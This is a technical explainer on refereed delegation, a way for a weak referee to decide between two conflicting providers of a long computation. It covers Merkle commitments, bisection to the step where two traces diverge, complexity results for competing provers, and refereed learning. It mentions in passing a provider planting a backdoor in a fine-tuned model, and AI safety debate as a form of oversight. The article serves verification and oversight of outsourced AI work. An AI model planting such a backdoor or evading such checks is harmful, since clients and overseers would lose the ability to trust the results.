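# Refereed delegation and bisection protocols for locating where two computations diverge

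## How a weak referee can judge between two conflicting computations

Refereed delegation lets a client hand a long computation to several outside parties without trusting any particular one of them, and work out who is wrong when their results differ. The parties that run the program and report a result are *providers* (some papers call them servers, provers or trainers). The *referee*, often the client itself, decides between them and can compute far less than the program requires. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and tried it on live cloud servers. Their guarantee, which later systems also aim for, is that the client gets the correct answer as long as at least one provider is honest.

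Refereed delegation was first meant for cloud customers, who rent machines they cannot inspect. Blockchain developers adopted the idea next, because computing on a shared ledger is expensive when every participant repeats it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) names Truebit, Arbitrum and Optimism as systems that rely on it. Governments may want something similar if they ever agree to limit AI development and need to check what runs in each other's data centres.

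### Two answers and no way to rerun

Suppose a client pays two companies to fine-tune the same language model, which means training it further on the client's data. Both companies get the same data and settings, but they return different files of several billion numbers each. One company may have stopped halfway to save money, used a faulty chip, or inserted a backdoor. The client can't settle the disagreement by inspecting the files, since a half-trained model looks much like a trained one.

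Rerunning the job would take the client as much computation as the job itself, and the client hired outsiders because it lacks the machines. Asking a trusted third party to rerun it is no better, because, as Arun and colleagues point out, a client who knew a trusted party with enough capacity would have given that party the work in the first place.

The client could also hire more providers and take a vote. Two providers who disagree would tie, so the client has to pay for at least three full runs, and the winning answer is correct only if most of the providers are honest. Five companies that all rent from one data centre also don't give truly independent answers. Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, point out that if the client pays providers for agreeing with each other, their cheapest plan is to settle on an answer together and run nothing.

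A cryptographic proof avoids all of this. The provider sends its result with a string of data that anyone can check and that nobody can feasibly produce for a wrong result. This works with a single provider, even a dishonest one. The drawback is the work needed to make the proof, but this has been falling quickly, so figures in older papers can mislead. In early 2025 Arun and colleagues put it at 10,000 times the work of the computation itself, or more. In November 2026 Solberg reported in *Sable* that proofs for a language model with 32 billion parameters take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), FlashProve, the system that Anthropic presented in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), takes roughly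 71 to 93 times as long as a model needs to process its input.

Training is further behind. According to Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step, and a training run has a great many steps. Arbitrary programs are worse still. Justin Thaler, in a16z crypto's *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, put the factor close to a million in 2025, and Ron Rothblum, who designs such proof systems, has since given a range of ten thousand to a million. (Narrow tasks do better: Rothblum's own system proves large batches of standard hashes at less than 250 times the cost of computing them.)

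A less obvious drawback is that the proofs Solberg and Anthropic's team built apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because a proof needs a function with exactly one correct output. In Solberg's tests, this version's first choice for the next token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions. For the proofs to cover what customers receive, a provider has to serve them the whole-number version. Song considers this a more serious objection than the overhead, because the model providers actually run is a different one.

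By comparison, refereed delegation requires at least two full runs, one by each provider. Arun and colleagues estimate the total at under ten times the computation of a single run, including the slowdown from making different machines agree. For training, that is far less computation than a proof requires. For inference, the gap has shrunk enough that some customers might accept the extra computation of a proof, especially since a proof doesn't require a second provider. Requiring a second provider is a problem when a company keeps its model's weights secret, because nobody else can run the model. Song rejects refereed delegation for public AI services for this reason.

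### The step where two runs part

The *state* of a program is everything it holds at one moment. For an ordinary program, this is the contents of registers and memory. In a training run, the state is the model's weights plus any other data the training algorithm carries from step to step. The *trace* is the sequence of states from start to end. Kong and colleagues picture it as a table with one row per moment, with the input in the first row and the answer in the last.

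Take a toy program that starts with the number 1 and, three times over, triples the number and adds 1. Two providers report these traces:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 1 | 4 | 13 | 40 |
| Provider B | 1 | 4 | 12 | 37 |

The final answers, 40 and 37, conflict. Both providers agree that the program held 4 after step 1, but they disagree about the value after step 2. The referee computes that step itself, gets 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, and finds that B is wrong. The referee would need to compute only one step even if the program had three billion steps instead of three.

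These protocols depend on the fact that such a step always exists. Write A's states as S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ and B's as S′₀, S′₁, …, S′ₙ. Both start from the client's input, so S₀ = S′₀. Their answers conflict, so Sₙ ≠ S′ₙ. Let i be the first position at which the two traces differ. Since i cannot be 0, there is a position before it, where the traces agree, so Sᵢ₋₁ = S′ᵢ₋₁. Only one state can correctly follow Sᵢ₋₁, but A and B claim different ones, so at least one of them made a false claim about step i.

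A step can settle the dispute only if both sides agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. B's third step is correct on its own, since 3 × 12 + 1 is 37, and a referee who checked only the last step of each trace would find no error in either one.

The providers can send their full traces to the referee only if the program is small. A model with eight billion parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 32 gigabytes, and a common training algorithm stores another 64 gigabytes, so a single state takes up 96 gigabytes. The referee therefore needs a way to compare states without receiving them and to search a long trace without reading all of it. To search the trace, the providers use *bisection*. They compare hashes of their states at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, keep the half that contains the disagreement, and repeat.

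### Holding a provider to its trace

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash. The functions used here are also *collision-resistant*, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Kong and colleagues make this precise by saying that an attacker who computes for time t should succeed with probability at most t²/2ⁿ, where n sets the strength of the function. With n = 256 and 2⁸⁰ steps of work, far more than any attacker is likely to do, the bound is 2⁻⁹⁶.

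If two providers send the referee the same hash, they hold the same state for all practical purposes. Once a provider has sent a hash, it can't change the underlying data without being detected. The hash is therefore a *commitment*, a short value that binds a party to data it has not yet shown. Without commitments, a dishonest provider could wait to see which step the referee was about to examine and rewrite its trace to fit.

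A plain hash has one drawback. To check a single number inside a 96-gigabyte state, the referee would need all 96 gigabytes in order to recompute the hash. A *Merkle tree* removes this problem by hashing the data in pieces and then hashing the hashes in pairs, until one value, the *root*, remains. Here is the tree for provider A's four states, where H is the hash function:

```
                r = H(e, f)
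              /             \
      e = H(a, b)         f = H(c, d)
       /       \           /       \
  a = H(1)  b = H(4)  c = H(13)  d = H(40)
```

Suppose A has sent the referee only the root r, and the referee now asks for the third state. A answers with the number 13 and two hashes, d and e. The referee then does the following:

1. It computes H(13), which should be c.
2. It combines that with d to compute H(c, d), which should be f.
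3. It combines e with that to compute H(e, f), and compares the result with the r it already holds.

If they match, 13 was the third leaf when A committed. This is a *membership proof*, and it works without the referee seeing the numbers 1, 4 or 40. The order of the pairs also fixes the position, because H(c, d) and H(d, c) differ, so A cannot pass off its fourth state as its third. To claim 14 instead, A would have to supply hashes that lead from H(14) up to r, which would require a collision somewhere on that path.

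The proof contains one hash per level of the tree. A tree with about a million leaves needs 20 hashes, and one with about a billion needs 30, which is under a kilobyte at 32 bytes per hash. Kong and colleagues use two layers of trees. The lower trees cover the pieces of each state, and the upper tree covers the sequence of states. A single root then commits a provider to the complete trace, and the referee can ask for any piece of memory as it stood at any point in the computation.

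The Merkle root only stops B from claiming later that its third state was something else. It doesn't make the data correct, since B can build a valid Merkle tree over 1, 4, 12 and 37.

### One honest provider

The *one-honest assumption* is that at least one participant computes and reports correctly, though the referee does not know which. A majority vote needs more than half of the participants to be honest. If nine providers out of ten collude on a false answer, a vote returns it. Under refereed delegation, the tenth provider wins every dispute because the referee decides by recomputing a single step. Every state in the honest provider's trace is correct, so any state the other side agrees with is also correct. When the narrowing ends, the referee recomputes the next state from the last agreed one and gets the honest provider's result.

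The referee's guarantee rests on the weak assumption that at least one provider is honest. Arun and colleagues consider several providers who all report different answers. If one is honest, the referee rejects the rest and accepts the right answer. If none is, the referee still rejects all but one, and accepts the remaining provider's wrong answer. Winning a dispute therefore doesn't by itself show that a provider's answer is right. If every provider reports the same wrong answer, there is no dispute for the referee to judge.

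A client therefore has to pick providers that are unlikely to collude or fail together. Arun and colleagues mention providers who share a data centre, the same example that spoils a vote. Another approach is to rely on rivalry between the providers instead of honesty. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, note that the two sides can be modelled as players in a game that only one can win, and that protocols of this type often seem to keep their guarantees when both sides are merely selfish. Kong and colleagues try to create this rivalry by paying a provider who breaks a collusion and tells the truth far more than one who goes along with it.

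In many systems, a single provider runs the computation and posts a result, and anyone who recomputes it and gets a different answer may dispute it as a *challenger*. The one-honest assumption then requires that someone honest is checking the result.

### Why honest runs must agree exactly

The argument about the diverging step assumes that only one state can correctly follow another. If two honest machines can start from the same state and reach different ones, a disagreement is not evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

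Randomness in the program is a fairly easy case. The client can hand out the seed of the random number generator along with the input, and every provider then draws the same "random" numbers. Rounding is harder. Neural networks mostly run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed count of significant digits, and a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary ones. Between 67,108,864 (2²⁶) and 134,217,728 (2²⁷) that leaves room for only every eighth whole number. The nearest neighbours of 100,000,000 are 99,999,992 and 100,000,008, and any result in between goes to the closest available value. So 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, and the order of a sum changes its result:

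- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not *associative*: regrouping the terms can change the total, so two machines can get different results without either malfunctioning. Arun and colleagues stress that this happens on hardware that follows IEEE 754, the common standard for floating-point arithmetic. Graphics processors add the same terms in different orders, depending on the chip and on how they split up the work.

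Most such differences are tiny, far smaller than the one in this example. But two states that differ in one final bit have completely different hashes, just as an honest state and a fabricated one do, so the referee cannot use the commitments to tell a tiny difference from a fabrication. The differences can also grow. A language model picks one token at a time and feeds each choice back in, and Solberg points out that a single changed choice changes every later token. Two honest providers can therefore return different texts.

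Suppose two honest providers take a dispute to the referee, and the search narrows it to one long sum that their machines added in different orders. The referee recomputes the sum in some order, and its result may match one provider or neither, so it will convict at least one honest provider of cheating. To prevent that, either the providers must make their runs *bitwise reproducible*, so that the same program and input give exactly the same bits on every machine, or the referee must accept some *tolerance*, a size of difference that it attributes to rounding. With a tolerance, a dishonest provider can try to keep its false results close enough to the correct ones to be accepted.

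## What complexity theory proves about two opposed provers

Complexity theorists studied a version of this problem without rounding about two decades before anyone tried refereed delegation on cloud servers. They asked how hard a question a weak referee can settle by listening to two provers who have unlimited computing power and contradict each other. The answer depends on the number of messages exchanged and on whether each prover can read the other's messages.

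### A judge and two lawyers

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) considers a weak computer that asks an all-powerful oracle for help over a noisy line. An adversary corrupts some of the replies, and the computer can't tell which ones. This is essentially the same as consulting several oracles of which at least one is truthful and at least one cheats. The paper illustrates the problem with a court case in which two lawyers know every detail, the judge has little time, and only one of the lawyers wants the judge to get the facts right.

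Some disputes are easy for the judge to settle. If the question is whether a large logic puzzle has a solution, the judge asks both lawyers for one and checks whatever they send. If neither sends a valid solution, none exists, because the truthful lawyer would have sent it. The judge couldn't conclude this with only one untrusted lawyer, who might be withholding a solution.

The same method works for much harder questions. One example is which side wins under perfect play in a board game that always ends after a *polynomial* number of moves (at most some fixed power of the board's size). If two oracles disagree, the judge has them play the game, each taking the side it predicted would win. The truthful oracle has the winning side and never makes a mistake, so it wins, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal. With more than two oracles, the judge has a disagreeing pair play,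 eliminates the loser and repeats.

Games of this kind are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. "Complete" means every problem in the class translates quickly into such a game, so the judge can settle all of PSPACE. Feige and colleagues also found that if the cheater sees the truthful oracle's messages before choosing its own, the judge can't settle anything outside PSPACE, even with secret coin flips.

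The second prover at first looked like a large gain, because few theorists expected a single untrusted prover to be enough for anything close to PSPACE. Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, then proved that one prover is enough for all of PSPACE if the referee can flip coins. So when the cheating prover can read every message, a second prover simplifies the protocol but doesn't let the referee settle any new problems. Feige and colleagues had left open what would happen if each prover could communicate privately with the referee.

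### What private lines add

A *refereed game* is the version with private lines. The referee is a randomized algorithm that runs in polynomial time. One prover, the yes-prover, tries to make it accept an input x, and the no-prover tries to make it reject. Each sees only its own exchange with the referee. A yes-or-no problem has a refereed game if one fixed referee meets two conditions:

- When the correct answer is yes, the yes-prover has a strategy that makes the referee accept with probability at least 2/3, whatever the no-prover does.
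- When the correct answer is no, the no-prover has a strategy that makes the referee reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the yes-prover does.

The 2/3 is arbitrary because the referee can replay the game many times and take the majority verdict. The definition does not constrain the prover on the wrong side, so it is another form of the one-honest assumption.

Refereed games with polynomially many messages decide exactly EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2^p(n) for inputs of length n and some polynomial p. Theorists believe that EXP is strictly larger than PSPACE. Chess on an n × n board is a typical EXP problem. Perfect play can last exponentially many moves, so the referee cannot simply watch the provers play the game to the end. *Making games short* (Feige and Kilian, 1997) proves that a referee can still settle such problems.

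Refereed games can't decide problems outside EXP, a limit that follows from an algorithm Koller and Megiddo published in 1992, as Gutoski (2005) explains in *Short Quantum Games*. The referee exchanges only polynomially many bits with the provers, so the tree of all possible conversations has at most exponentially many nodes. Finding the best strategies in that tree is still difficult, because the provers hide their messages from each other and may need to randomize. A complete strategy fixes a reply to every possible question, and there are doubly exponentially many such strategies. Koller and Megiddo avoided listing them by working with weights on sequences of moves instead of whole strategies. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree, which is exponential time for these games.

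For the other direction, Feige and Kilian used *arithmetization*, which turns statements about a computation into statements about polynomials. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) later adapted the technique to circuits, where it is easier to follow. The exponentially long computation can be treated as an enormous circuit, with the input at one end, the answer at the other and layers of simple gates in between. As with the diverging step of a trace, the provers must agree on some layer and disagree on the next.

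The referee needs a short fingerprint of each layer to find that place. A polynomial evaluated at a random point works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, whereas such a prover could find collisions in a hash. For example, if a layer has the values 1, 0, 1, 1 at positions 0 to 3, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 3 modulo the prime 101 passes through them. Changing any value changes the polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree on at most 3 of the 101 possible points. Comparing them at one random point therefore reveals the difference with probability at least 98/101, or about 97%. The real protocols use polynomials in many variables, which keeps the degree low even when a layer has exponentially many gates.

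The referee asks one prover for the polynomial along a curve of points, and asks the other for the polynomial's value at a single point on that curve. The first prover doesn't know which point the referee picked, because a liar who knew it could make up a polynomial that gives the right value there. If the first prover's polynomial is wrong, it is wrong almost everywhere on the curve, so the honest prover's value will probably contradict it. Keeping the point secret prevents a prover from fitting a false polynomial to the check, much as collision resistance prevents it from fitting false data to a Merkle root.

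### Fewer messages, weaker referees

Feige and Kilian proved that the problems a referee can decide by questioning each prover in a single round are exactly those in PSPACE. A PSPACE problem has a circuit with exponentially many gates but only polynomially many layers, so the referee can prepare questions about every layer and send them all at once instead of searching for the disputed layer.

It is harder to prove that the short game can't decide more. A strategy is now a table that gives the probability of each answer to each question. One can find a nearly optimal table by starting with equal probabilities and repeatedly shifting weight towards answers that would have done better against the opponent. But the table has exponentially many entries, too many to fit in polynomial memory. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010), Feige and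 Kilian's algorithm, an early relative of this method, guesses the entries one after another and reads each only once.

The order of the conversations matters as well as their length. Gutoski and Wu (2012) showed in *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* that a referee that finishes its whole conversation with the yes-prover before starting with the no-prover can decide only problems in PSPACE, however long the two conversations are. Assuming EXP is larger than PSPACE, a referee that can decide every problem in EXP has to go back and forth between the provers, using one prover's answers to choose questions for the other.

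In the shortest game, each prover sends one message and the referee decides without asking any questions. This game defines the class S₂ᵖ. If the answer is yes, some message y makes the referee accept whatever the other prover sends, and if the answer is no, some message z makes it reject whatever the other prover sends. The definition involves no probabilities, even though a prover in a refereed game may pick its message at random from exponentially many.

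Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, trace the equivalence to a result of Althöfer and of Lipton and Young, who showed that a short list of messages does nearly as well as the best random strategy. If k messages are drawn from that strategy, the list's success rate against any given reply falls more than ε below the strategy's with probability at most e^(−2kε²). There are 2^m possible replies of m bits, so once k exceeds m·ln 2/(2ε²), some list falls short by at most ε against all of them. For 1,000-bit replies and a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points, about 35,000 messages are enough. The prover can send the whole list as one message and let the referee average over it.

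| Messages exchanged with each prover | Problems the referee can settle |
|---|---|
| One (an answer, no question) | S₂ᵖ |
| Two (a question and an answer) | PSPACE |
| A fixed number, three or more | At least PSPACE, at most EXP |
| Polynomially many | EXP |

The case in the third row still seems to be open. Gutoski and Wu described it as unknown in 2012, and *Class Description*, an undated online catalogue of complexity classes, still lists as an open question whether every fixed number of messages gives PSPACE.

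The names of these classes can be confusing because papers count the exchanges differently. Gutoski and Wu count each message as a turn, so they write RG(2) for the game with one question and one answer. Feige and Kilian count rounds, so they call the same class RG(1). Gutoski and Watrous (2004), in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, use "turn" for a question together with its answer.

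### Provers that can afford the work

These theorems don't give a client a protocol it can use, because they limit the referee's work but not the honest prover's. To answer a question about an n × n chessboard, the honest prover may have to solve the game, which takes exponential time. A cloud company that agreed to run a program once can't do that much computation.

Kol and Raz point out that even when a computation needs very little memory and would fit in a circuit with s wires, Feige and Kilian's protocol may make the provers work for longer than any fixed power of s. Kol and Raz therefore replaced it with a protocol in which the honest prover's work is polynomial in s.

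Their protocol can also use more rounds to reduce communication. For a circuit with d layers and any number of rounds r up to about log d, the parties exchange d^(1/r) bits, times a factor polynomial in log s. With a million layers, d^(1/r) is 1,000,000 for one round, 1,000 for two and 100 for three. In the three-round version, the referee uses the first two rounds to search for the disputed stretch, each time comparing fingerprints at roughly 200 layers spread over what remains. Together, these rounds narrow the million layers to at most 200. In the last round, the referee asks about all the remaining layers together. It then works forward from the agreed end, and the first prover whose polynomial fails a check is the liar. In the best comparable protocol with a single prover, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008), the number of rounds grows with d itself.

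Canetti, Riva and Rothblum independently found a one-round protocol of this kind for circuits that are shallow and regular enough to have a very short description. (Their other protocol uses hashes and a logarithmic number of rounds, and works for any program.) Kol and Raz's protocol also requires the short description. Without it, the referee's work can grow to a power of s, which would remove the advantage over running the circuit itself.

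The factor that depends on log s is also large. For a circuit with about a billion wires, Kol and Raz's formulas give up to 37,800 coefficients per polynomial at 22 bits each, or about 100 kilobytes, and each layer needs 30 such polynomials. By comparison, a Merkle proof for a billion items takes under one kilobyte. The polynomials protect even against a lying prover with unlimited computing power, but a client willing to rely on SHA-256 gains little from that.

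The honest side's workload has also been a concern in AI safety, where researchers have proposed that two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. In the original proposal, the honest debater might have to consider exponentially many lines of argument to beat a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if its opponent takes exponentially many. The computation can call on human judgement at individual steps, and the judge has to supply it only a few times. This assumes that someone can write the reasoning out as a computation with steps small enough to judge separately, which is hard to do for many of the questions people would want debated.

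### Choosing the better of two models

A client may also want to know which of two models is more accurate, which rerunning them cannot show. For example, two companies might each offer a model that predicts how proteins interact, and both might run their models faithfully. Checking a single prediction means making the proteins in a laboratory and imaging them. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues show that with two opposed provers, the client can run just one such experiment itself.

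Write f for the truth, h₀ and h₁ for the models, and L(h) for a model's average error on the inputs the client cares about. The client should end up with a model h that satisfies

L(h) ≤ α · min(L(h₀), L(h₁)) + η

except with some small probability. Here α is the permitted multiplicative slack and η the permitted additive slack.

If α = 1, so that only the additive slack η matters, the client could test both models on about 1/η² random inputs. For a slack of one percentage point, this takes around 10,000 experiments. In an earlier single-prover protocol by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), the prover runs these experiments, but the client still needs about 1/η correct answers of its own, here about 100, to catch a prover who makes up results.

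The client sends both provers the list of inputs and asks for the true answers and the models' predictions. If the reports match, they are correct, because one prover is honest. If they differ, the client picks one disputed value and checks it itself. The prover that got that value wrong is the liar, so the client accepts the rest of the other prover's report. The client needs only this one check, with no bisection, because the disputed values don't depend on each other.

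The provers still have to do those 10,000 experiments, but they would need far fewer with a little multiplicative slack. With α = 1 + ε, the models run on about (1 + 1/ε²)/η inputs, and the provers do experiments for only about 1 + 1/ε² of them. For ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, that is around 100 experiments and 100,000 predictions per model, ignoring constant factors.

Additive slack is a poor fit for very accurate models. If one model is wrong on one input in ten million and the other on three in ten million, a random sample of a million inputs will probably contain no error by either. Canetti and colleagues add that if the client can't detect differences smaller than η, a company has no reason to push its model's error below η.

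They therefore also treat the case with no additive slack. Only inputs on which the two models disagree can separate them, and a random sample of about 1 + 1/ε² of these would be enough. But such inputs may be so rare that the client can't find any, and if it asks the provers for some, a dishonest prover can send ones that favour the model it prefers. Checking individual values doesn't help, since each input may be a real disagreement even when the list as a whole is rigged. Instead, the client draws a random number and asks for the input at that position in a fixed ordering of all the disagreements. Only one answer is correct, so a prover who gives a different one can be caught. The positions depend on running totals, and the client can resolve a disputed total by repeated halving, because two provers who disagree about a sum must disagree about the sum over at least one of its halves.

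When every input is equally likely and each prediction is either right or wrong, the client gets a model whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. For other distributions and other measures of error, the factor rises to 3 + ε. In both cases the client makes only one check itself. With one prover, the client would have to look up the correct answer for almost every possible input to reach the same accuracy.

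The provers do most of the work, as in the original refereed games. If they know nothing about the models, they may have to query them on exponentially many inputs (about 10³⁰ for 100-bit inputs). Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol without additive slack can avoid this when the models are black boxes. Letting the provers see inside the models doesn't help in general either, because a protocol that avoided the exponential work could then solve 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle that most theorists believe takes exponential time. The protocol would have to distinguish a perfect model from one that errs on a single input, and that input could be the solution to the puzzle. The provers can do less work if they already know, for example, that the models' predictions depend on only a few bits of the input.

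## Finding a diverging step by bisection

In the dispute game that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum designed for cloud servers, an honest provider can defend its result for an ordinary program with roughly one extra run of the program plus some hashing, and the referee executes a single instruction. The game works for any deterministic program, and it doesn't need private channels because no question has to be kept secret. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, restate it for a machine with ordinary addressable memory.

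### The search

Providers A and B run a program of n steps from the same initial state S₀. Each state has a Merkle tree over its memory, and everyone can compute the root for S₀. The referee tracks two positions in the trace, *low* and *high*, and the roots the providers claimed at each.

1. A and B each send the root of their end state. If the roots match, there is no dispute.
2. The referee sets low = 0 and high = n.
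3. While high − low is more than 1, the referee computes the midpoint, mid = ⌊(low + high)/2⌋, and asks both providers for the root of their state at mid.
4. If the two roots match, the referee sets low = mid. If they differ, it sets high = mid. It stores the new roots and goes back to instruction 3.
5. Once high = low + 1, the referee carries out the one-step check on the step between them.

Some programs halt before n steps. Nehab and Teixeira let a finished machine repeat its last state, so both traces have the same length. A provider that misses a deadline or sends a malformed answer loses immediately, since otherwise a provider about to lose could stop replying.

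### Checking one step

When the search ends, the referee has one root that both providers accept for the state before the disputed step, and two conflicting roots for the state after it. The referee has none of the memory, but a machine instruction reads and writes only a few words of it, so A can send just those in an *access log*. Each entry contains the type of access (read or write), the address, the value stored there beforehand, and the hashes that connect this value to the root.

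Suppose the memory has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, which hold 7, 2, 5 and 9. The instruction is to add cell 1 to cell 2. The agreed root is H(H(H(7), H(2)), H(H(5), H(9))), and the check goes as follows:

1. The referee reads cell 1. The log gives the value 2 and the hashes H(7) and H(H(5), H(9)). The referee combines them and confirms that they lead to the agreed root.
2. It reads cell 2 in the same way, from the value 5 and the hashes H(9) and H(H(7), H(2)).
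3. It adds 2 and 5 itself and gets 7.
4. To write 7 into cell 2, it combines H(7) with the two hashes it has just used for that cell. The result is a new root, H(H(H(7), H(2)), H(H(7), H(9))).

The referee can reuse the old hashes for the write because they cover only cells that the instruction did not change. It now has the root of the correct next state without having seen the contents of cells 0 and 3. A wins if this root matches the one A claimed, and otherwise B wins.

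In a real machine, the state also includes the instruction and the counter that points to it, so the referee reads those first. Otherwise A could choose which instruction the referee runs. The referee also computes each address the instruction accesses and rejects a log that lists a different one. With about a billion words of memory, a step that accesses five of them needs about 5 kilobytes of hashes. The referee needs its own implementation of every instruction, and blockchain projects such as Cartesi design virtual machines around this check.

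### Why the honest provider wins

Throughout the search, A and B agree at low and disagree at high. This holds at the start because both begin with S₀ and report different end states. It continues to hold because the referee moves low only to a position where the roots match and high only to one where they differ. Each round halves the distance between low and high, rounding up or down if it is odd, so the distance reaches 1 after at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds. One step then remains, and A and B agree on the state before it but disagree on the state after it.

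Suppose A is honest. Then the agreed state at low is correct, and so is A's claim about the next state. A also has the memory contents it needs to produce a valid access log, so it passes the check.

If B is the honest party, A has to produce a log that leads from a correct root to a false one. The referee does the arithmetic itself and checks every value in the log against the root, so A loses unless it has a valid membership proof for a value that isn't in the memory. Producing such a proof requires a hash collision.

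This argument holds whatever the liar sends, even roots that don't correspond to any real memory contents. The liar can also read the honest provider's reply at each midpoint before deciding whether to send the same root. This gives it some choice over which step the referee checks, but it loses whichever step that is.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), which sets out the Truebit system, describes how a provider could exploit hash collisions by substituting false states that have the same roots as the correct ones. A challenger who compared only roots would accept them. For any fixed hash length, such collisions become likely even by accident once a task is long enough, but with 256-bit hashes that length is far longer than any feasible task. Even at around a hundred new hashes per step, a run of 2⁴⁰ steps produces only about 2⁴⁷ hashes, and Kong and colleagues' bound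 is still negligible at 2⁸⁰.

### A trillion steps

A processor core that executes three billion instructions per second takes about six minutes to execute 2⁴⁰ (1,099,511,627,776) instructions. Suppose B makes an error at step 700,000,000,000 and its trace stays wrong from there on.

| Round | Midpoint | Roots | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 549,755,813,888 | Match | 549,755,813,888 |
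| 2 | 824,633,720,832 | Differ | 274,877,906,944 |
| 3 | 687,194,767,360 | Match | 137,438,953,472 |
| 4 | 755,914,244,096 | Differ | 68,719,476,736 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 40 | 699,999,999,999 | Match | 1 |

Over the 40 rounds, each provider sends 40 roots, which at 32 bytes each come to 1,280 bytes. The referee then checks step 700,000,000,000.

The referee can finish in fewer rounds by asking for more roots at a time. Fifteen evenly spaced roots divide the disputed stretch into 16 parts, and the referee keeps the part that ends at the first mismatch. Since 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰, the search takes 10 rounds instead of 40. Each provider now sends 150 roots, which total only 4,800 bytes. If each reply takes hours, the 16-way search is clearly better.

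### Rounds, messages and recomputation

In general, splitting the stretch into k parts takes log n / log k rounds with k − 1 roots per provider in each. To finish in r rounds, k has to be about n^(1/r), the same pattern as in Kol and Raz's protocol for circuits. For 2⁴⁰ steps:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Roots per provider per round | Total sent by each provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 1 | 1.3 kB |
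| 16 | 10 | 15 | 4.8 kB |
| 1,024 | 4 | 1,023 | 131 kB |
| 1,048,576 | 2 | 1,048,575 | 67 MB |

Truebit reduces communication further by having only the provider send roots. The challenger compares them with its own and replies with the number of the first one that differs. With 16 roots per round (Truebit's provider repeats the endpoint), the ten rounds add up to about 5 kilobytes. By the paper's formula, the final check adds about 4 kilobytes for a memory of 2³⁰ cells, so the complete record of a dispute over a trillion steps takes about 9 kilobytes.

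The providers' extra work depends on what they kept from the original run. A provider that kept nothing and restarted from the beginning for every midpoint would need about 39 more runs to settle a dispute near the end of the 2⁴⁰ steps. Nehab and Teixeira avoid this by having each provider keep a copy of its state at low and continue from there or from the midpoint it has just reached. It then reruns n/2 steps, n/4, n/8 and so on, which add up to less than one full run. Each provider also has to hash its entire memory at every midpoint, which can take longer than the rerun if the program holds a lot of data but runs briefly.

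Providers can avoid most of the rerun by saving states along the way. If they save k evenly spaced states at each level, they only have to rerun the disputed interval, which is 1/k of the run, then 1/k of that interval, and so on. In total they repeat 1/k + 1/k² + … = 1/(k − 1) of the run. Arun and colleagues apply this to training, where the repeated computation is under 6% of the original run with 20 saved states per level and under 1.1% with 100. Storing the weights of a model with eight billion parameters takes a few hundred gigabytes for 20 states and a few terabytes for 100.

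Some computations have enough structure that the parties can skip the search. The Truebit paper gives the example of multiplying two n × n matrices. The challenger names one entry of the product that it thinks is wrong and lists the partial sums leading to its own value. The provider must point to a partial sum that doesn't follow from the previous one, and the referee checks that single addition. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the multiplication takes a billion products, while the challenger sends 1,001 partial sums and the referee computes one product.

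### Traces that separate and rejoin

Bisection finds a step where the traces diverge, but this may not be the first such step. Two traces can separate, become identical again, and separate a second time. Here is an eight-step program in which B makes two errors, at steps 2 and 7:

| Step | Instruction | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Double | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Add 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | Double | 14 | 16 |
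| 4 | Round down to a multiple of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | Add 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | Double | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | Add 1 | 25 | 26 |
| 8 | Double | 50 | 52 |

The referee compares the states after step 4. They match, so it discards the first half. The states after step 6 also match, but those after step 7 differ. The referee checks step 7, where 24 + 1 is 25, and rules against B. It never checks step 2, where B also made an error.

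The missed error did no harm here because the rounding at step 4 erased it. But bisection can also find a harmless error and miss the one that makes the final answer wrong. Suppose the program adds 2 at step 4 and rounds at step 5. After step 4, A has 16 and B has 18, so the referee keeps the first half and ends up at step 2. Both traces still return to 10 after the rounding, and the wrong final answer still comes entirely from step 7. The referee correctly convicts B, whose claim about step 2 is false, but the error at step 2 doesn't explain why B's machine gave the wrong answer.

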